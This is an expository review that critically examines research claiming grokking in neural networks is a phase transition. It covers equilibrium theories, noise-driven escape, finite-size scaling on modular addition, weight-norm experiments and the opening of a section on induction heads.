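Rubin and colleagues solved these equations numerically for P = 401 and N = 1,000, without training any networks. The mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over this interval a falls from 1 to 0.7. Most of this drop occurs because the minima must stay level, which requires a²u to stay constant. Since u is proportional to 1/σ⁴, a must fall in proportion to σ², a drop of 23 per cent.

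These values depend on an extra penalty, γq³/3, which is sixth order in the weights. Rubin and colleagues chose its form for simplicity, but the theory needs some term of this kind, because without one the expression falls without limit as q grows and the weights have no equilibrium. The penalty also determines where the transition occurs. The two minima are equally deep when a²u = 2√(γ/3), which for their γ of 0.0001 corresponds to a noise variance of about 0.236, close to the numerical result. Making γ 16 times larger would halve this variance. A more natural sixth-order penalty gave them similar results under a further approximation, but ordinary weight decay has no such term. The figures of 0.227 and 0.175 therefore apply to one choice of penalty and are not properties of modular addition.

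The calculation also differs from what Nanda and colleagues found in trained transformers, which used only a few frequencies. In the theory, the network as a whole treats all nonzero frequencies alike on both sides of the transition. An individual neuron takes on a particular phase, which sets where the peaks of its waves lie.

### From equilibrium to a delay

Rubin and colleagues' theory describes equilibrium, but grokking is a delay during training at a fixed setting. They do not calculate how long a network takes to reach equilibrium.

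The approximations also remove the gap between training and test error. In the teacher–student model, they replace sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. In modular addition, the network trains on the whole table, so there are no held-out pairs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation removes the generalization side of grokking and leaves only feature learning.

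To fill this gap, they trained more networks on 600 examples, with a stronger cubic part (ε = −1.2), for 7 million epochs. They used width as the control parameter and trained 50 networks at each of three widths. Reducing the width from 2,800 neurons to 700 quadruples u, and two outer minima appeared in the measured distribution of overlaps. In the narrowest networks, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then fell sharply. These networks' fit to the cubic part on test data also kept improving after progress on the training data had slowed.

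This experiment shows a change in the equilibrium state and a delay in the same set of networks. It doesn't show that one causes the other, and three widths are too few to compare the length of the delay with the distance from the transition. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that first-order transitions are a potential mechanism of grokking.

### An exact corner in time

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, derive the delay exactly, in much simpler models. In one of them, each input is a single number. Positive examples lie above ε, negative ones lie below −ε, and the gap between them is empty (ε is now half the width of this gap). The student learns a threshold b and classifies inputs above it as positive. Without regularization, gradient descent moves the threshold smoothly towards the average training input m,

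b(t) = m + (b(0) − m)e^(−t).

Suppose b starts high, ε is 0.1 and the lowest positive training example is at 0.3. The training error reaches zero when b falls below 0.3, but the test error reaches zero only when b falls below 0.1 and enters the gap. If m is 0.05, the delay between these events is ln(0.25/0.05), or about 1.6. If m is 0.099, the delay is about 5.3, and if m is above 0.1, the test error never reaches zero.

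Just before it reaches zero, the test error falls linearly with time. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order phase transition, with training time as the control parameter. They give it a critical exponent of 1 because the error is proportional to the first power of the time remaining. The corner in the error curve comes from the hard edge of the data, not from any change in b's behavior as it crosses 0.1. The model does have a static boundary at m = 0.1, with zero final test error below it and positive error above it. The delay grows without limit as m approaches this boundary from below.

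In their second model, the two classes fill separate balls in D dimensions, and the student learns the direction of a plane between them. The exponent is (D + 1)/2. It depends only on how densely the data fill the edge of each ball, so it doesn't change with the initial weights or the regularization. However, the change becomes less sharp as D grows, whereas a phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows. At D = 9, the exponent is 5, so halving the time left until the error reaches zero cuts the error by a factor of 32, and the curve flattens out long before it gets there.

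The ball model also predicts how the delay varies between runs. With many examples and weak regularization, the weight along the line between the balls settles quickly, while the other weights decay slowly. Runs that reach zero error during this fast stage have delays that vary with their initial weights. All the other runs have the same, usually longer, delay. Žunkovič and Ilievski do not expect the formula to fit real networks closely, but they do expect to see the two groups of runs there.

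To connect these models with a large-size limit, they studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. However long the row is, a suitable network can convert the task into separating points in a space of fixed dimension. In one version, the test error dropped suddenly by 1/4, which they call a first-order transition. The drop is this large because a cell's neighbours have only four possible states, so the error can change only in large steps.

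### Depth and the order of the transition

Ziyin and Ueda classify transitions by how the lowest achievable loss changes with the strength of weight decay. In a first-order transition the slope of this curve jumps, and in a second-order one the slope is continuous but its rate of change jumps. In their experiments, linear networks with one hidden layer had a second-order transition at a weight decay of about 0.45, and those with two hidden layers had a first-order transition at about 0.15. In the limit of infinite depth, the lowest loss itself jumps. They prove that this can't happen at any finite depth, even in nonlinear networks.

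Under ordinary weight decay, depth determines the order of the transition because, near zero weights, a network with D hidden layers can reduce the loss only by an amount proportional to b^(D+1), where b is the typical size of a weight. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to b². With two hidden layers, the loss reduction is proportional to b³, which the penalty exceeds when b is small enough, so zero weights are always a local minimum. Ziyin and Ueda propose a penalty proportional to b⁴ as a remedy, since it would be too weak near zero to create this minimum.

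This theory concerns whether a network learns anything at all. It averages the loss over all inputs, so it has no separate memorizing and generalizing phases. But one of Ziyin and Ueda's experiments suggests a source of delay. They started networks with weights near zero and added noise to the training steps. The loss decreased steadily in networks with one hidden layer, but in deeper networks it rose slowly and then fell steeply, as one would expect if noise had to push the weights over a barrier.

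### Escape driven by noise

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that escape from a metastable state causes grokking. Near a first-order transition, a system can remain in such a state, which is a local minimum but not the lowest one. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid well below 0 °C. A network in a metastable state would stay there until random fluctuations carried it over the barrier to a lower minimum.

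The fluctuations come from training on small random batches of examples. Their strength acts like a temperature proportional to the learning rate η divided by the batch size B. The standard formula for escape over a barrier of height E then gives a waiting time τ that obeys

ln τ = constant + kEB/η,

where k is a positive constant. The waiting time is very sensitive to the settings. If the last term is 5, doubling the batch size raises it to 10 and makes the wait about 150 times longer.

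Ersoy and Wiesner trained a linear network with three layers of weights on a task with two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. Starting from ordinary random weights, it learned both features in about 10 epochs. They then prepared trapped networks by training them with weight decay too strong to keep one or both features, and lowered the decay to 0.32. A network that had lost only the weaker feature took about 5,500 epochs to recover it, and one that had lost both took more than 10,000. They also trained a trapped network on only 25 examples. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs before falling sharply.

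The main test measured the waiting time τ at five learning rates η between 0.0005 and 0.005, averaging over 50 seeds at each. A straight line through ln τ against B/η explained 99.1 per cent of the variance. This is not decisive, because a straight line would still explain about 91 per cent if τ were simply proportional to 1/η. The batch size B was 64 throughout, so its predicted effect remains untested. Varying B at a fixed learning rate would be a better test, because a lower learning rate slows down all of training.

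The paper's formulas also conflict with its description of the experiment. For the weaker feature, they imply that the states with and without it have equal loss at a weight decay of about 0.295. At the stated value of 0.32, the state without the feature has the lower loss, so learning the feature would raise the loss. A plot caption gives the weight decay as 0.03, at which the state with the feature would have the lower loss, so it is unclear which value was used. At 0.32, the formulas give a barrier of about 0.028, but the paper reports 0.003. The height fitted from the waiting times is 0.15, which Ersoy and Wiesner attribute to the many other directions in weight space.

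Even if the exponential law holds, applying it to grokking requires explaining why ordinary training would end up in a trap. In this experiment, the experimenters set up the trap themselves, and the network that started from random weights showed no delay. A linear network also cannot memorize its examples, so the training error never reached zero. Ersoy and Wiesner accept this and argue that memorization may not be necessary for grokking.

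Grokking does not always require batch noise. Nanda and colleagues used all the training pairs in every training step, which removes this noise, and their transformers still grokked. The models of Žunkovič and Ilievski also have a delay without any noise or barrier.

### Delay without a barrier

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) proposes a simpler law, in which weight decay gradually shrinks the weights after memorization and the network generalizes once their squared norm V falls below a threshold. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks V at a rate proportional to ηλ, so the delay is

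ln(V at memorization / V at the threshold) / (2κηλ),

where κ is a correction for AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent. After fitting κ and the threshold at one setting, the law predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7 per cent, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest.

Under the norm law, doubling the learning rate halves every delay, whereas under the escape law it shortens long delays by a much larger factor than short ones. The norm law has predicted delays in runs that were not used to fit it, while the evidence for the escape law is a fit to five points.

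*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) connects a threshold to a delay in another way. Yang attaches a probe to the network to sort its internal states into clusters. At first, all the cluster centres coincide. This arrangement becomes unstable when the probe's precision exceeds a threshold, the reciprocal of the largest variance of the internal states along any direction. The separation between the centres then grows from a tiny initial value, as the weights do when they leave a saddle.

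In modular arithmetic, the network crossed this threshold within about 40 steps but did not generalize until thousands of steps later. The delay scaled roughly as weight decay to the power −1.23, and none of the three runs without weight decay generalized. Yang concludes that the plateau comes after the transition, while the network stays near a saddle point.

Halving the noise near a saddle adds a fixed amount to the delay, whereas halving the temperature at a barrier squares the exponential factor in the waiting time. Yang's threshold, however, is a property of the probe, which observes the network without affecting its training. A threshold that the network crosses after 40 steps is also a poor predictor of when it will generalize. The dependence on weight decay is more informative and broadly compatible with the norm law's predicted power of −1.

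### Grokking as a relaxing glass

A liquid that cools too quickly to crystallize can become a glass, whose disordered molecules move extremely slowly towards a more stable arrangement. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) interprets grokking as this kind of relaxation, with training loss as the energy. Memorization corresponds to rapid cooling, which leaves the network in a glassy state, and generalization corresponds to the slow relaxation that follows.

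The main evidence concerns entropy, which here measures the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that generalizing solutions occupy more volume than memorizing ones with equally low training loss, so a network that explored all of these settings evenly would usually generalize. Ersoy and Wiesner report that the study found no entropy barrier between memorizing and generalizing solutions, in contrast to Rubin and colleagues' account of grokking as a first-order transition.

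The absence of such a barrier does not rule out Rubin and colleagues' transition, because their barrier lies between two values of a single neuron's overlap. In the mixed phase, neurons can cross it one at a time, so the whole network can pass through a series of intermediate states with no large barrier between them. The result does count against the idea that an entire network stays in a memorizing state until it crosses one barrier to a generalizing state.

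*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* also introduces an experimental optimizer, WanD, based on a physics method for exploring states of different energies evenly. WanD removes the delay without constraining the weights and finds generalizing solutions with a large norm. Zhang and colleagues present these solutions as counterexamples to the claim that grokking depends only on the weight norm reaching a suitable range. A small norm therefore cannot be necessary for generalization in all cases, though the norm law may still predict the delay under AdamW, where weight decay and generalization occur together.

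A glass can relax slowly without a critical point, so this account can explain a delay without a phase transition, but it does not yet predict how long the delay will be. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that the entropy analysis does not directly describe the training dynamics, and attributes the delay to weak gradients once the training loss is low. The larger volume of generalizing solutions can explain where a network would end up if it explored freely, but the length of the delay also depends on how fast training changes the weights.

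## Evidence from varying system size: finite-size tests of grokking

A glass-like relaxation and a phase transition can produce equally steep curves, and finite-size scaling is the usual way to distinguish them. Bi and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to apply it to grokking, training nearly 10,000 small transformers on modular addition and analysing them with the Binder ratio and the susceptibility, two measurements from the physics of magnets.

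### Fluctuations in a magnet

Both measurements use the fluctuations of the order parameter m as well as its average. The Binder ratio is

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets are averages over many measurements. In a large magnet above its critical temperature, m follows a bell curve centred on zero, which gives U = 0. Below that temperature, m stays close to one of two opposite values, which gives U = 2/3. A larger magnet comes closer to 0 on the hot side and closer to 2/3 on the cold side, so its curve of U against temperature is steeper. The curves for different sizes therefore cross at the critical temperature. If every spin couples equally to every other, U is about 0.27 at the crossing for any large magnet.

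Uncoupled spins have no such crossing. Without a field, a system of N uncoupled spins has U = 2/(3N) at every temperature, so a larger system's curve lies below a smaller one's everywhere.

The susceptibility is the response of m to a small field, and in equilibrium it equals N times the variance of m, divided by the temperature. At T = 1 it is about 11 for 100 fully coupled spins, 117 for 10,000 and 1,170 for a million, so it grows as the square root of N. For uncoupled spins, N times the variance never exceeds 1. A susceptibility peak that keeps growing with system size is therefore evidence for a transition, and one that levels off is evidence for a crossover. *Emergent flocking dynamics in chemorepulsive active colloids* (2026) reports that, in simulations of flocking particles, fluctuations at the transition grew as roughly the 1.08th power of system size, or about 15-fold between sizes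 50 and 600.

A first-order transition has two further signs. Near the transition, the system can be in either phase, so a histogram of m has two peaks. The Binder ratio U can also turn negative. For example, U is about −2.3 if a tenth of the measurements fall in the magnetized phase and the rest are near zero.

### Two sweeps of modular addition

Bi and colleagues took the modulus p as the size and the fraction of pairs used for training as the control parameter. To obtain m, they fed held-out pairs into each trained network and recorded the 128 numbers that it passes to its output layer. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these numbers give their variance along 128 perpendicular directions. The order parameter, which Bi and colleagues call the spectral head–tail contrast, is

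m = ln(variance along the top five directions / variance along the other 123).

The contrast m is 0 when the top five directions hold half the variance, 4.6 when they hold 99 per cent, and 9.2 when they hold 99.99 per cent. Unlike restricted loss, it can be computed without knowing which frequencies a network uses. Bi and colleagues trained networks from 50 random seeds at every combination of modulus and training fraction, and averaged m over the last 40 checkpoints of each run.

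| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Moduli | 13 primes, 53 to 251 | 6 primes, 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Where the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a growing peak | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

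The contrast rose more steeply with the training fraction at larger p, and the crossings showed no significant drift with size. To test for a crossover, Bi and colleagues fitted the height of the susceptibility peak with a power of p, which grows without limit, and with a curve that levels off. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on the fitting errors. With one peak per prime, an AIC difference of 11.4 means that the squared error of the levelling curve is 2.4 times that of the power law, and a difference of 16.8 means that it is 16 times as large.

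Bi and colleagues conclude that the change behaves like a transition, but leave its order unresolved. The negative Binder ratios at the two largest primes suggest a first-order transition, as Rubin and colleagues predict for their two-layer networks. But wherever Bi and colleagues looked for two peaks in the distribution of contrasts across the 50 seeds, they found only one. They also failed to extract critical exponents, with estimates of one exponent ranging from 0.5 to 3.0.

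This test could have failed, because the curves might not have sharpened or the crossings might have drifted. There is also good reason to use many seeds. In a network of 12,000 parameters, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that changing the number of processor threads, which only alters rounding errors, changed whether the network grokked for about a sixth of 300 seeds, but the proportion that grokked stayed about the same. The rate over many seeds can therefore be reproducible near a boundary, even though a single run there is weak evidence.

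### The logarithm and its zero

The Binder ratio U depends on where the order parameter's zero is set. Symmetry fixes the zero for a magnet, but the contrast has no such symmetry. A normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has U = 0 if its mean is 0 and about 0.65 if its mean is 9, although the fluctuations around the mean are the same.

An equally reasonable definition of m would compare the average variance per direction in the two groups instead of the totals. This would add ln(123/5), about 3.2, to every value of m without changing the networks. Suppose that m has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 at one size, and a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 at another. Both sizes have U = 0.59, so their curves meet. After adding 3.2 to both means, the values of U are 0.64 and 0.63, so the crossing has moved.

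Bi and colleagues acknowledge the missing symmetry and call their measure "Binder-like". They argue that the usual limits of 0 and 2/3 no longer apply but that the curves should still cross at a transition. That argument holds if only the scale of the distribution of m changes with system size. Adding a constant to m generally breaks this condition, so relying on the crossing requires a reason to set m to zero where the top five directions hold exactly half the variance. Subtracting the mean of m first would remove the dependence on where zero is set.

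The negative ratios are also sensitive to single extreme seeds. If 49 seeds had a contrast of 1 and one had 8, U would be −4.4, but without that one seed it would be 0.67. Bi and colleagues checked the effect of trimming extreme seeds and treat the negative ratios as a warning sign, not as proof of a first-order transition.

Bi and colleagues define susceptibility as the variance of m across seeds multiplied by the number of seeds, which is always 50. For a magnet, the variance is multiplied by the number of spins. They correctly argue that a constant multiplier cannot affect whether the peak grows or levels off, but the physical multiplier depends on size. In the fully coupled magnet at T = 1, the variance itself falls as the number of spins grows. The scaling law that Bi and colleagues cite also implies a variance that falls with size or, at a first-order transition, stays level. The standard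 theory therefore does not predict a variance that grows with p for either a continuous or a first-order transition.

The logarithm could produce this growth. The contrast has no upper limit, and its curves rise as well as steepen at larger p. If half the seeds near the boundary have a low contrast and half a high one, the variance is the square of half the gap. Widening the gap from 4 to 8 would raise the variance from 4 to 16, even if the boundary became no sharper. Bi and colleagues chose a logarithm so that strongly ordered networks would not bunch up at the top of a bounded scale. Repeating the test with the share of variance in the top five directions, which cannot exceed 1, would show whether the growth persists.

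For numerical stability, Bi and colleagues add 10⁻⁶ to every eigenvalue, so the bottom group sums to at least 0.000123. This caps the contrast at 9.0 if the top five variances sum to 1, and at 11.3 if they sum to 10. The averages plotted near the boundary lie roughly between 6 and 11, so some could partly reflect the overall size of the activations. Recomputing the contrast with a smaller added constant would show whether they do.

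The competing curve, A(1 − e^(−bp)), is also a weak alternative because it can never grow faster than in proportion to p. If the peak rises faster than that over the measured range, the power law will fit better even if the peak levels off later. The largest modulus is only 4.7 times the smallest in the first sweep and 2.7 times in the second. Bi and colleagues describe the comparison as a test against one simple alternative, and a fairer test would include S-shaped curves.

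### Five directions and one branch

Bi and colleagues call the cut-off of five directions operational. They reached the same conclusion with three, while using ten weakened the separation. But the circular solution to modular addition needs two directions for each frequency, a cosine and a sine, so a cut after five splits the third pair. If all the frequencies were equally strong in the recorded numbers, a network with two frequencies would have a very high contrast, one with three would have a contrast of ln 5, or 1.6, and one with five would have a contrast of 0, although all three networks would generalize. Nanda and colleagues found that the number of frequencies varies between seeds, so part of the variance may come from differences among networks that have all learned the rule.

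Estimating the crossing point also involves choosing which crossings to count. Thirteen curves form 78 pairs, and a pair can cross more than once. Bi and colleagues kept the crossings on what they call the dominant branch, so that stray ones would not obscure the common structure. The boundary for addition was 0.411 in the original analysis of the first sweep and 0.390 for the selected branch. Selecting crossings that lie close together also reduces their spread, so applying the same rule to simulated crossovers would show how often it finds a shared crossing where none exists.

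The smaller spread in the second sweep is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sweep only covered training fractions between 0.36 and 0.46, and any crossing it found had to lie in that range. Crossings drawn uniformly at random from that range would have a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.029. The reported mean of 0.418 and spread of 0.019 differ only moderately from these values, if the spread is a standard deviation.

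### Whether p is a size

A grokking experiment usually has no built-in large-size limit, as Zhao notes, so the researcher has to choose one. The choice can follow from a theory. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), for example, the probability of each state depends on a function multiplied by a factor proportional to the length of the input sequence, and the transition becomes sharp as this factor grows. Bi and colleagues had no such derivation and chose the modulus p because increasing it enlarges the task within a single family while the network and optimizer stay the same. Prime moduli also keep the task's structure uniform, since a composite modulus would introduce subgroups.

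Increasing p enlarges the task, but the network's width stays at 128. With p = 53, every input number could have its own direction, but with p = 397 there are about three times as many input numbers as directions. At a training fraction of 0.4, the network has to fit about 1,100 pairs when p = 53 and 63,000 when p = 397. Bi and colleagues accept that the task would eventually outgrow the network, but they take the orderly sharpening as a sign that this has not yet happened. Repeating part of the sweep at widths of 64 and 256 would be a better check. If the crossing moved, it would depend on the size of the task relative to the network.

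The amount of training per pair also changes with p. Each run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 pairs. At a training fraction of 0.4, that allows about 18,000 passes through the training set for p = 53 but only 325 for p = 397. A batch also covers nearly half the training set for p = 53 and less than 1 per cent for p = 397, so training is noisier for larger problems. Networks that had not generalized by the end may have needed more steps.

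Results from other experiments make this a serious concern. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports that, across 384 configurations of a simpler network trained on modular addition and division, the time to generalize scaled roughly as the training fraction to the power −2.04. Halving the fraction therefore roughly quadruples the time to generalize. If the same law held for the transformers, raising the budget from 40,000 to 160,000 steps would move a boundary caused by the time limit from a training fraction of 0.4 to about 0.2.

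Networks in other experiments have grokked at training fractions well below 0.39. Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalized with 30 per cent of the pairs for p = 113, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) used 20 per cent for p = 97 because larger fractions removed the delay. These differences do not rule out a transition, since critical temperatures also vary between materials. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) conflicts more directly with a fixed boundary, because it found that the critical fraction decreases as p grows. This is plausible because each number appears in about 2fp training pairs at training fraction f, which at f = 0.4 is 42 pairs for p = 53 and 318 for p = 397. If networks with larger p need a smaller fraction of the table but also get fewer passes through the data, the two effects could partly cancel and make the boundary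 seem fixed. Training every size until the number of successful seeds stops changing would test this.

### Avalanches of gradients

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) varies the number of parameters, N, instead of the task. It treats gradients like strain in an earthquake model, assigning each parameter to a node of a random graph. Every node whose gradient is among the largest tenth passes 30 per cent of its value to its neighbours, which may push them over the threshold in turn. The size of an avalanche is the total number of times nodes do this. Wang fits the largest avalanche size as N^D, using eight network sizes from 81 to 2,001 parameters with six seeds each, and proposes the exponent D as the order parameter.

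The exponent rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards. Replacing the gradients with independent random numbers gave 0.99. Wang interprets the crossing of 1 as a phase transition. But the value of 1 is largely built into the probe, because the threshold always selects a tenth of the parameters, which makes the number of initial events proportional to N whatever the gradients are. N grows 25-fold from the smallest network to the largest, so an exponent of 1.20 means that the number of events per parameter rises by a factor of 1.9, and an exponent of 0.90 means that it falls by about a quarter.

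The exponent D also comes from a single fit across all eight sizes, so it does not describe any one network. That leaves no sizes for testing whether the change in D sharpens as the networks grow. Finite-size scaling is part of the definition of D, but it does not test for sharpening as it does for a magnet.

The task was XOR, or determining whether two bits differ. The networks trained on all four possible inputs, so there were no held-out data and they could not generalize late. Wang acknowledges this and considers it an advantage, because it separates the change in the gradients from the difference between training and test accuracy. Without late generalization, however, the experiment does not involve grokking in the usual sense.

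The companion paper, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), uses addition modulo 59 with a held-out test set and six transformers of 6,635 to 115,003 parameters. D fell from 1.12 before generalization to 0.92 after it, the opposite direction from XOR. Wang suggests that both tasks are drawn towards a shared critical state at D = 1. However, a D of 1.1 would then occur after learning in XOR but before learning in modular addition, so D alone cannot identify the phase.

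In the XOR study, the redistributed gradients had entered training, so the probe itself could have caused the result. The companion study usefully ruled this out by computing the avalanches from copies of the gradients. In runs that never generalized, D stayed above 1, and it separated from its values in the successful runs 100 to 200 epochs before generalization. But no crossing was evident when Wang plotted D against the training epoch. It appeared only after Wang shifted and rescaled each run's time axis to put generalization at zero. This is a sensible way to compare runs that learn at different times, but it is possible only after test accuracy has risen. The study supports a change in the pattern of gradients around the time of learning, but it does not vary a control parameter that could move a settled network from one phase to another.

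### A renormalization account

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) carries the analogy with the magnet furthest. The squared weight norm corresponds to the magnetization. Weight decay corresponds to the magnetic field, because it multiplies the squared norm in the loss just as the field multiplies the magnetization in the energy. The training epoch serves as an inverse temperature, so training corresponds to cooling.

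Chen and colleagues trained 30 two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons on half of the addition table modulo p = 97. All of them reached 99 per cent test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. The variance of the squared norm across runs, which stands in for the susceptibility, peaked at epoch 118, while average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145. In a large magnet, the susceptibility peaks at the same temperature at which magnetization appears. Chen and colleagues put the critical point at epoch 145, on the grounds that grokking is about generalization. By then the variance has been falling for 27 epochs, although in theory it should diverge at the critical point. Finite size can shift a peak and could explain the gap between the two epochs, in which case the gap should close at larger p or width.

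Renormalization derives a system's behaviour near a critical point by repeatedly merging neighbouring spins into blocks and working out how the blocks couple. A system slightly away from the critical point moves further from it at each step, and the rate determines the critical exponents, such as the ½ in the square-root law for the magnetization. Neurons have no neighbours, so Chen and colleagues arranged them in a line with strongly coupled neurons close together. They defined the coupling of two neurons by how the loss responds to changes in both their norms. Merging adjacent pairs then gave five exponents, which differed by 1 to 10 per cent from the values fitted directly to the training curves.

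Both sides of this comparison are fragile, so their agreement is less impressive than it first appears. The merging step depends on a regression over 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, weighted towards the centre. The central combination has a weight of 1, its neighbours in epoch have 0.21 and those in weight decay have 0.05. The central combination therefore outweighs the other 64 together, yet the regression has to estimate three coefficients for each of its two outputs.

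Three of the direct fits use different stretches of training, each covering only about a threefold range of distance from epoch 145. The fit for the order parameter uses epochs 180 to 256, when nearly all the networks had already generalized. Chen and colleagues also set the zero of the field by convention, at a weight decay of 15, the value they used for the main runs.

Arranging the neurons along a line gives only weak evidence that the system is one-dimensional. The closest pairs couple only 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant ones, but the formulas that relate the exponents to dimension assume short-range coupling. Chen and colleagues compare their ordering with a random one, which shows no decline with distance, but a random ordering of any matrix would show none on average. A stronger control would shuffle the couplings among the pairs and then apply the same ordering method,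 because a method that places strongly coupled neurons close together may produce some decline even from pure noise.

The most informative part of the study varies the modulus p. Across seven moduli, the spread in the epoch at which runs reached 50 per cent test accuracy, relative to the average epoch, fell roughly as p^−0.71. The timing therefore becomes more uniform as the task grows, but averaging has a similar effect without a transition. The relative spread of an average of p independent contributions falls as p^−0.5, and that of an average of p² contributions falls as p^−1.

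Chen and colleagues call their framework an effective description and acknowledge that trained networks are not samples from an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the variance of the squared norm predicts how much its average will change after a small change in weight decay. They could test directly whether this holds for trained networks, since they have already trained networks at five values of weight decay.

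### Holding the weight norm fixed

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) instead set the weight norm and measure how long the network then takes to generalize.

In ordinary training on addition modulo 59, their two-layer networks generalized when the norm had fallen to about 55. This value varied by only 1 to 2 per cent for training fractions between 0.30 and 0.65, which makes it look like a threshold. To test that, they rescaled all the weights after every step, from a point between memorization and generalization onwards, to keep the norm at a chosen value. With 40 per cent of the pairs and 16 seeds per setting, the median times to generalize were:

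| Norm held at | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every norm, so a norm of 55 is not a threshold they have to cross. Over most of this range, raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value roughly doubled the time. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

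These experiments also show how a time limit can create a boundary. Truong and colleagues had concluded from earlier, shorter runs that a high norm prevents grokking. None of the networks held at a norm of 71.0 generalized within 20,000 steps, but most did when given 30,000. A boundary in the training fraction could arise the same way.

The effect of the norm depends on the architecture. Many transformers contain layer normalization, which rescales the activations and so cancels changes in the size of earlier weights. In a transformer with layer normalization, holding the norm of a group of weights fixed changed the delay by at most a factor of two. When layer normalization was absent, the exponential law returned and was about twice as steep. Bi and colleagues' transformers use layer normalization, so these results do not carry over to them directly. Chen and colleagues' networks do not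 use layer normalization.

Kataria uses the weight norm as an indicator of the regime. In all 14 runs where generalization came substantially later than memorization, the norm decreased between the two, typically to 0.42 of its earlier value. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) uses the size of the initial weights as a control parameter and finds that increasing it moves a network smoothly from ordinary learning to grokking, as expected of a crossover.

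The same quantity can be an order parameter in one experiment and a control parameter in another. With a gas, one can set the pressure and measure the volume, or the reverse, and both experiments trace the same curve. If norm and weight decay were related in this way, a network held at a given norm should behave like one that reached that norm through weight decay. Truong and colleagues found this for low norms. For high norms, they argue that no weight decay produces delays as long as those of networks held at such norms. However, the ordinary runs in that comparison used a weight decay of 1 or more, and elsewhere they report that networks with a weight decay of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, those networks would have needed about 13,600 steps, close to the 13,426 for networks held at 62.8. The two experiments may therefore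 agree for high norms as well.

The energy of a magnet determines which quantity is the field and which is the magnetization. For a neural network, researchers have assigned these roles themselves, and a formula with the right form is not enough to justify the assignment. The fixed-norm experiment is a stricter test. A network whose norm is held at 62.8 memorizes the training pairs, stays in that state for thousands of steps and then generalizes. The norm affects how long this takes, but it is the same before and after, so in these networks it cannot be the order parameter that distinguishes memorization from generalization.

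## Evidence from observing language models: the induction-head loss bump

Nobody can write down the correct weights for predicting human text, so claims of phase transitions in language models rely on observing the models during training. The best-known claim concerns a small bump in the loss curve early in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) linked the bump to induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. They called the event a phase change and tentatively compared it to melting ice.

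### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next, in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The vector at "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for positions that carry a record of "Mrs", and attends to "Dursley".
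3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the output, which raises its logit.

This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A standard transformer needs two layers to do this, because a head scores each position using only the vectors at that position and the current one. The vector at "Dursley" contains no information about "Mrs" until an earlier layer adds it.

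In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a test of this description in two-layer models. His group replaced each head's attention with an idealized pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. The previous-token head kept 99 per cent of its contribution, but the induction head, which also matched longer patterns, kept only about 65 per cent.

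### Bump, score and attention

Olsson and colleagues tracked three quantities during training. The bump is a short period in which the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. During the rest of training, the loss curve keeps getting flatter.

The in-context learning score measures how much a model's predictions improve when it has more preceding text. It is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages, so it is negative when the extra context helps. A score of −0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

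An attention head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the tokens an induction head should attend to when the model reads 25 random tokens repeated four times. A perfect induction head would score close to 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly would score at most a few hundredths. The tokens are random so that ordinary word associations can't raise the score.

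### The 34 models

The study covered 34 models, with one training run for each. The small models had one to six layers, and the six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in the same narrow window of training in which the in-context learning score grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Olsson and colleagues place this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, although they give 1 to 3 billion in their notes on the small models. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little improvement in the score.

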